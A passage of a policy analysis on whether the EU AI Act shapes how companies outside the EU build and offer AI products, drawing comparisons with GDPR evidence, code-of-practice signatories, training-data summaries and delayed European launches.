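Siegmann and Anderljung call the GDPR's de facto effect "strong", although they describe it as limited in the United States. Their evidence is weak. They cite a 2019 Princeton undergraduate thesis in which Jeremy Colvin found that 58% of popular websites offered Americans both deletion and portability. For the claim that companies outside Europe were adopting GDPR compliance worldwide, they cite speaking notes that the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf prepared for events on 25 May 2018. The GDPR began to apply that day, so he could not have measured what companies did afterwards.

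They also cite Greenleaf for Microsoft's demands on its suppliers and multinational clients' pressure on Australian firms. Their case study of data protection does not use the measurements by Peukert and colleagues or Frankenreiter's coding of privacy policies, both published the same year. The 58% is hard to reconcile with Frankenreiter's low scores for what US sites promised Americans in October 2018. Part of the gap may be due to different samples and definitions, or to timing, since companies were preparing for California's privacy law in 2019.

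Siegmann and Anderljung report a counterexample, WhatsApp's 2021 update, which treated Europeans differently. They also doubt that the GDPR is a good guide to the AI Act, for three main reasons. Data rules apply at the start of production, when a company collects its data, so keeping two systems is expensive. The GDPR has a wider reach abroad than the AI Act. And the EU had helped spread the idea of privacy as a human right, which made customers elsewhere more receptive.

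The argument that the AI Act reaches less far than the GDPR is largely correct, though the final Act narrows the difference by covering foreign systems whose output is used in the EU. The GDPR protects an EU company's customers abroad, whereas EU product-safety law, on which the AI Act is largely based, applies to imports but not exports. A German firm could generally sell a non-compliant hiring system in Brazil without breaking the AI Act. If even European companies followed the Act's rules in products they sell only abroad, that could therefore be evidence of a de facto effect.

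Later research only partly supports Siegmann and Anderljung's point about production. Many websites met the GDPR's requirements late in production, by adding a notice shown only in Europe or a clause beginning "If you live in the EEA". This makes the GDPR a better guide to the AI Act's notices and individual rights than they supposed. Their caution is justified for duties that affect training, because the GDPR studies barely cover the systems in which companies store and process data.

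### Other forecasts

Alex Engler, writing for the Brookings Institution in 2022, expected the Act to have a global impact but only a limited Brussels effect. According to *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025), he thought companies would differ greatly in how well they could avoid the rules, separate their EU business or lobby against strict application. Many smartphone apps, for example, already come in national versions. Siegmann and Anderljung report that Engler expected a single standard mainly on international platforms such as LinkedIn, whose hiring algorithms would be hard to divide.

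Engler was more confident than Siegmann and Anderljung that companies would tell users worldwide when they are talking to a chatbot. The evidence on consent notices supports the more cautious view, because websites often omitted them for Americans even though they already had the software to display them. But chatbot notices are less of a nuisance than consent notices and don't stop a company from earning advertising revenue, so more companies may leave them on everywhere.

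Marco Almada and Anca Radu (2024) ask whether exporting the Act successfully would be desirable. In Crum's summary, they argue that the Act promises to protect fundamental rights but relies on product-safety law, a much narrower tool. A company can test a hiring system, document its error rate and add human oversight without giving a rejected applicant an effective remedy. If other countries or companies copied this approach, they could spread European procedures without the protection the Act is meant to provide.

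Crum also cites a 2025 article by Almada and Nicolas Petit on the Act's narrow idea of risk and its split enforcement, in which national authorities supervise most high-risk systems and the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The narrow idea of risk matters for measuring a de facto effect, because a count of companies that use EU-style documentation worldwide would not show how well people outside the EU can challenge a decision.

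Crum thinks "experimentalist governance" describes the Act's influence better than the Brussels effect does. The political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin use this term when several governments face the same problem and nobody knows the best solution. Each government tries its own rules, watches the others and copies what works. Crum points out that the Act leaves many standards to be written later and regulates high-risk uses and general-purpose models quite differently. Other countries would find it hard to copy such an unfinished system, and the EU may revise it after learning from them.

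This argument is mainly about de jure influence. Governments can learn from each other whether or not companies voluntarily change their products, and a company can adopt EU testing for all its customers even if no other government copies the Act. But the delay of the high-risk rules supports Crum's view that the Act is still provisional, and companies have less reason to rebuild a worldwide product around requirements that may change.

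Crum argues that AI applications are easy to adapt to each market, even in cars and medical technology. Siegmann and Anderljung expect medical devices to be hard to adapt, because a change may force a manufacturer to repeat expensive safety studies. Their argument is stronger where regulators approve the whole device, and Crum's is stronger where a manufacturer can turn off a feature with software, as Tesla did.

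Crum also doubts that a few companies will dominate AI as they dominate internet platforms, since customers can replace one model with another. Such competition seems more likely among applications than among the most powerful models, which few companies can afford to train. The Act could therefore have a de facto effect on these models, while thousands of companies adapt the applications built on them for each region.

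### Matching AI duties to GDPR findings

None of these papers compares the Act's duties one by one with the later measurements of the GDPR's effects. The table does, and its last column marks each prediction as a published forecast or a new inference.

| AI duty | Closest GDPR finding | Prediction | Origin of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice or label that a company can switch by location | Non-EU sites showed consent notices half as often in New York as in Paris | Many companies will show it only in Europe | Siegmann and Anderljung describe the switch; the comparison is a new inference |
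| Individual right that a clause can confine to the EU | Of 52 US sites that met most GDPR items for Europeans, ten did so for Americans | Most companies will reserve it for people in the EU | New inference |
| Documentation and testing done once per model | Promises about contractors and internal practices grew in US policies | The work will often cover the version sold everywhere | Siegmann and Anderljung make the forecast; the comparison is a new inference |
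| Components supplied to other firms | Suppliers' scripts affect thousands of sites, but Google requires consent only for visitors from certain European countries | Changes inside a component will spread, while contract terms may stay regional | Siegmann and Anderljung describe the contracts; the comparison is a new inference |
| Prohibited use | Facebook made face recognition opt-in for Europeans but left it on for many Americans | Companies will remove the feature only where the ban applies | Siegmann and Anderljung expect little effect; the comparison is a new inference |

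The prediction about notices has good support, because several crawls from different countries found similar gaps. It applies best to a message in a chatbot's interface, which a company can easily turn on or off by location. It applies less well to a mark inside an AI-generated image, because the provider can't tell from the user's location where people will see the image. Someone in Ohio can create an image that a newspaper in Berlin then publishes. Providers may find it simpler to mark every image than to guess where each one will be seen. This last point is inferred from how images circulate and not from the GDPR evidence, since websites under the GDPR could usually tell where each visitor was.

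American law may also make the AI Act's effect hard to isolate. California has required some companies to disclose bots since 2019, so an American company that labels its chatbot might be following that law rather than the AI Act. Siegmann and Anderljung found no study of whether companies had extended the Californian disclosures to users elsewhere.

Article 86 of the AI Act is the closest match to the GDPR's individual rights. It lets people ask for an explanation when an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. A company that uses the same software to reject job applicants in Munich and Dallas could offer explanations only to those in Munich, just as companies limited deletion to people in the EEA. The software supplier might still build the explanation tool into every copy. The company could then use it in Dallas too, but applicants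 there would have no right to an explanation under EU law.

The evidence for documentation and testing is weaker. A company would find it hard to limit a risk assessment of a single model to some customers, and the same is true of its contracts with third parties. Davis and Marotta-Wurgler found such contracts more often in US privacy policies after the GDPR, but a promise in a privacy policy is very different from a safety test.

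Testing also benefits people outside the EU only if its results affect the product they use. Suppose a developer tests a model for the EU and finds that it gives dangerous medical advice. Americans benefit if the developer retrains the model, but not if it only adds a filter for European users. The number of companies that test their models would therefore be a poor measure of the de facto effect, much like the number of privacy policies rewritten in 2018.

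EU requirements could spread further through AI components, such as language models, than through their makers' own products. A recruitment company that builds on another firm's language model may need information about how the developer trained it, and Siegmann and Anderljung expect such customers to demand compliance in their contracts. The developer could respond by improving the model for everyone, but it could also offer documentation about training only to European customers, or forbid high-risk uses. For example, OpenAI's 2022 rules for GPT-3 barred uses that helped decide who got credit, jobs or housing.

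Enforcement could change all these predictions over time. Websites cut back on outside providers in May 2018, then added them again while regulators issued few fines. Under the AI Act, fines for most breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's turnover, but Crum expects them only after long exchanges between regulators and companies. If he is right, companies may extend some protections out of caution when the rules begin and withdraw them later.

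### Where the analogy fails

Peukert and colleagues could detect a small average change because they had tens of thousands of websites outside the GDPR's scope. Only a handful of companies develop the most powerful AI models, and one company's decision could affect hundreds of millions of people, so their average response would mean little. Reputation, politics or a chief executive's views could matter more than any general tendency. A small group can also coordinate more easily. Siegmann and Anderljung mention the EU's voluntary code on online hate speech, which Google and Facebook applied worldwide.

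Treating Americans differently may also cost an AI developer more than it costs a website, because a website needs only a new setting, whereas a developer might have to train a second model. GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million to train in 2020, and the most powerful models have since become far more expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that applying an EU rule everywhere costs a developer 50 cents a year for each user outside the EU, and a separate model costs $100 million a year. The developer will then use the compliant model everywhere unless it has more than 200 million users outside the EU.

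But developers often don't need to train a second model. They can adjust a finished model with a little extra training, filter its answers or turn off a feature for European accounts. If a filter costs $200,000 a year, the same developer will confine the change to Europe once it has more than 400,000 users elsewhere. Such late changes may not be enough to comply. This is partly a technical question, which Siegmann and Anderljung considered open in 2022. The answer may depend on the duty, since a filter can block an illegal image but can't make training data more representative.

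A company can also withhold a product from the EU or release it there later. Few websites responded to the GDPR by blocking Europeans, since they would have lost existing visitors. An AI company launching a new feature has no European users of it to lose, so it can launch in the United States first and decide about Europe later. Until it prepares a version for the EU, it has no compliant product to offer in other countries. The law may then greatly affect what Europeans can use without changing how the company treats Americans.

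## What companies outside the EU have done in response to the AI Act

By December 2026, most of the leading American AI developers had signed the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act. About 4% of the non-EU companies in a large international dataset cited the Act in their public documents. There is little evidence so far that the Act has improved AI products for people outside the EU. Companies have delayed or withheld some AI products in Europe, but mostly because of other EU laws, above all the GDPR.

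These results are early because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, and the Commission could not enforce the duties for general-purpose models before August 2026.

### Companies that cite the Act

The most quoted figure comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which found that 47% of the companies citing the AI Act in their disclosures had their headquarters outside the EU (Hajdari, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington to Tokyo*). This is a share of the companies that cite the Act, not of all non-EU companies. Most companies in the dataset are from outside the EU, so even if only a small share of them cite the Act, they can make up almost half of those that do.

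Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) describes the dataset, which covers 2,972 companies. Of these, 13% say they follow a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of that group name the AI Act. That makes about 205 companies, or 7% of the total. Combined with the regional shares that Hajdari reports, the figures imply roughly the following:

| Headquarters | Companies in the dataset | Companies citing the Act | Share |
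|---|---|---|---|
| EU | At most 676 | 109 | At least 16% |
| North America | 600 | 38 | 6% |
| Asia | 1,279 | 27 | 2% |
| All countries outside the EU | At least 2,296 | 96 | About 4% |

The EU share is a minimum because the 676 European companies include Swiss, Norwegian and other non-EU firms. The 28% figure for Asian firms must be their share of the non-EU companies that cite the Act, although Hajdari calls it their "citation rate". Twenty-eight percent of the 1,279 Asian firms would be about 358, which is more than the total number of companies in the dataset that cite the Act.

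Hajdari also writes that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. But having headquarters outside the EU doesn't exempt a company, because the Act also covers foreign firms that sell AI in the EU. Information technology firms make up almost 40% of the non-EU companies that cite the Act, and many of them probably sell in Europe. To find a de facto effect, we would need to know whether these companies also follow the Act in products they sell only outside the EU.

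The Foundation used a language model to search companies' public documents, and analysts checked at least 10% of the sample. The Foundation recorded only what companies stated explicitly, so it didn't count those that follow the Act without naming it. The sample favours companies with a high market value and many employees, so it provides little evidence about small firms. This was the project's first year, so there is no earlier figure to show whether more companies now cite the Act.

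Non-EU companies that cite the AI Act in a report are more likely than EU companies to have a clear AI plan and board oversight, and to be open about the data they use. The Act may not be the cause, since companies that already take AI governance seriously are probably the ones that mention a foreign law. Citing the Act is much like adding GDPR wording to a privacy policy, which many American sites did in 2018 without giving Americans new rights.

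Checks on how AI affects people are rarer. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assess whether their AI could harm employees' rights. In the whole dataset, only 12.4% of companies report a policy to ensure human oversight of AI systems.

The Act has nevertheless become the framework cited most often by companies that name one. Only 12% of them cite the voluntary risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, and 10% cite international ISO standards. The EU has thus influenced how companies describe AI governance, even American companies that could have cited an American framework instead.

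### Who signed the code of practice

AI developers' internal practices are better evidence, because a change made while building a model can reach every customer. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of these models, while its chapter on safety and security is only for the few that make the most advanced ones.

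Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission at one point named 28 signatories, but a later version of *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) names 21. The organisations that were dropped from the list were not leading AI developers. Both versions include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

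Meta refused to sign the code. According to Annexa, a website about complying with the Act, Meta's head of global affairs said it created legal uncertainty for model developers. Large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories either.

In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised signatories more predictable enforcement, focused on whether they follow the code. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

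Signing the code has a de facto effect outside the EU only if the work done under it changes the models people there use. Any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including Meta, has to meet the underlying duties whether or not it signs, and the code is only the easiest way to prove that it meets them.

### What developers publish under the code

The safety chapter concerns the model itself, so a developer that tests for dangerous abilities before release will normally test the same model that it sells in the United States. This practice began before the EU adopted the Act in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023. Meta published one in February 2025, although it later refused to sign the code.

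Californian law now overlaps with the code too. The state requires developers above certain thresholds to report risk assessments and safety measures for large models, according to Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO. Americans would probably have much of this protection without the AI Act, then. The code may have made developers' safety work more detailed or harder to abandon, but the fact that a developer has a safety framework is not evidence of that.

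The Act has a clearer influence on training-data summaries. Providers must publish a summary of the content they used to train each general-purpose model. In August 2026, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin found 39 of these summaries and thought another 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

The summaries cover models or model families that companies also sell outside Europe. Anthropic and Mistral publish a separate summary for each model, while Google uses one document for a whole family. Anyone can read the summaries, so the duty to publish them benefits people outside Europe in a way that a right to deletion does not.

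AIAL gave most of the training-data summaries a C for transparency and a C− or D for usefulness. Under the official template, companies should state which websites they collected data from, but no provider listed them. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without saying which version. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content, so it is unclear whether it did. OpenAI had a summary for its model GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, though AIAL acknowledges that one summary might legally cover both. MiniMax was the only Chinese provider for which AIAL found a summary.

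These documents are also partly a product of Californian law, which since January 2026 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The two influences can be partly separated using the EU's template, because a company that fills it in is following the EU, whatever California requires.

Copyright policies could have a larger effect. The Act requires providers to respect EU copyright law, which lets publishers opt out of having their work used for commercial data mining. According to the Act's recitals, providers should respect these opt-outs wherever they train the model. If a developer's crawler skips a French newspaper that has opted out, the model sold in Ohio will also be trained without the skipped articles. An American newspaper that opts out could benefit too if the crawler treats all publishers alike.

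Outsiders can hardly check whether this happens. AIAL found that some companies, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, so publishers can't tell which ones to block. Providers also rarely explained how they keep up with requests from rights holders.

The Commission has powers that outside researchers lack. Its AI Office can demand documents and access to models, order a company to withdraw a model and impose fines, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recently had, where the EU was affected and how they had changed their safety practices in response.

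If these questions lead OpenAI to supervise its models more closely during development, people everywhere could benefit. Such a change would also be stronger evidence of a de facto effect than a signature. But it would be hard to isolate the Commission's influence, because both companies had their own reasons to react to incidents that made headlines worldwide.

### AI products delayed or withheld in the EU

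Withholding a product from Europeans is the strongest form of differentiation. Some American newspapers did this in May 2018 when they blocked European readers. Withholding products has been more common among AI developers than blocking was among websites.

The best data come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these releases, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or never arrived, compared with 7% for the UK. Meta had the highest rate in the EU, at about 26%.

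GovAI's researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each of the 68 delays and non-releases. They tentatively attributed 56 to regulation, mainly data protection law and especially its rules on training with personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

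The best-known cases also mostly involve older laws:

| Product | What happened in the EU | Law involved | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI suspended it in Italy in 2023 after an order from the data protection authority | GDPR | Returned about four weeks later |
| Apple Intelligence | Apple withheld it in 2024 | Digital Markets Act | Became available in spring 2025 |
| Meta AI in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram | Arrived 18 months after the US launch | GDPR | Became available in spring 2025 |

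The Digital Markets Act is the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. Apple objected to the law's requirement that it make its products work with competitors' products. The AI Act didn't cause these delays, so they don't show how companies respond to it.

TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Google launched AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, in Europe nine months later than in the United States, and at first in only eight member states. TechRepublic also reported that Meta had released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, writes that Google, Apple and Meta cited laws including the GDPR, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act as reasons for caution. Many European policymakers suspected the companies of slowing their launches to make a political point.

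The comparison with the UK gives some support to the companies' explanation. British and EU data protection laws are broadly similar, yet delays were more common in the EU. GovAI's researchers think this is because EU regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they apply to language models. But the UK also has neither the Digital Markets Act nor the AI Act, and a company that wanted to put pressure on the EU would have had little reason to delay a product in the UK.

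A company can also withhold only part of a product. Anthropic let European developers build its Claude 3 Opus model into their applications on the same day as American developers, but Europeans had to wait 71 days for the web version.

Delays became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in Europe. GovAI's researchers suggest that the companies had built up their compliance departments and that regulators had clarified the law. They think US national security policy may now be the greater barrier. US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable, a publicly available model, and Mythos, a more restricted one.

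A developer might end a delay by retraining the model for everyone to satisfy a European regulator, which would be a de facto effect, or just by adding a filter for Europeans. The release dates that GovAI's researchers compared don't show which of the two happened.

### The dispute over whether the Brussels effect is fading

Commentators draw opposite conclusions from this record. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, argues that it is too soon to dismiss the effect. Its main evidence is the Thomson Reuters Foundation's data, especially the finding that more of the non-EU companies citing the Act are based in the United States than in any other country. American companies make up 35% of that group, but that is only about 34 companies.

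The article adds that the Act controls access to the EU market, covers foreign providers and carries fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover. These are good reasons for an American company to obey the Act in Europe, but they don't explain why it would do so in America. On that point, the article argues only that separate governance systems may be too complex and costly. It gives no evidence of what they cost, and it acknowledges that "influence is not the same as impact".

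American critics also emphasise the Act's reach. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, objects that it imposes significant costs on American developers because they are the main suppliers of AI to Europe. This too is a complaint about what the law requires of companies that sell in the EU, not evidence that they follow its rules elsewhere.

Those who think the Brussels effect is weakening often cite what other governments have done, which is evidence about the de jure effect but not about what companies do. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* finds that few countries are copying the Act. Peru has passed two laws that resemble it, and only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks.

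The EU's postponement of the high-risk duties affects companies more directly. A study described in the University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* calls the recent changes a "partial retreat". Companies that had planned to redesign a product for all customers now have more time to find out whether a separate European version would be cheaper.

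An American employer that tests its hiring software for bias may have reasons other than the AI Act. Colorado, for example, passed a law in 2024 on AI in areas such as employment and housing. Similarly, a company that marks AI-generated images in all its markets may be doing so to comply with Chinese rules, which have required visible labels and hidden markers since September 2025.

The effect of pressure from Washington is less clear. The Trump administration opposes international AI rules and criticised the code of practice, but the largest American developers other than Meta signed at least part of it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the EU would keep enforcing its rules. Critics within the EU also said the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources.

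After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI. If it succeeds, EU-style rules could spread further, but because a treaty required them and not through the Brussels effect.

In the Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025), the think tank's Zach Meyers takes a position between the two sides. He points out that the EU buys about 30% of the world's imported services, and that Meta earns 22% of its revenue in Europe and Apple 24%. A carmaker that finds EU rules too strict can sell its cars elsewhere, but an online service can't replace lost European users that way, because it already has access to customers in other countries and serving more of them costs it almost nothing. This helps explain why companies eventually launched many of the delayed products in Europe.

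But Meyers thinks companies will apply EU rules only in Europe if customers dislike the results. Microsoft sold a version of Windows without its media player only in the EU, and as of January 2025 Meta had not offered its paid, ad-free versions of Facebook and Instagram outside Europe. In such cases, g in the formula given earlier is negative, because applying the rules elsewhere would annoy customers there instead of gaining their trust. The same could happen with AI rules if they make a chatbot slower or less useful.

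People on both sides of the debate over whether the AI Act will influence companies outside the EU tend to overstate how much the GDPR did. An article in The Brussels Times says that multinational firms more often than not adopted GDPR-style standards across their operations. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) finds the Brussels effect less apparent for AI than it was for online shops and social media. In October 2018, only ten of the 150 US sites in Frankenreiter's sample promised Americans more than half of the GDPR protections he looked for. If AI companies extend few of the Act's protections to people outside the EU, that would not necessarily mean the Brussels effect has faded, because many websites did the same under the GDPR.
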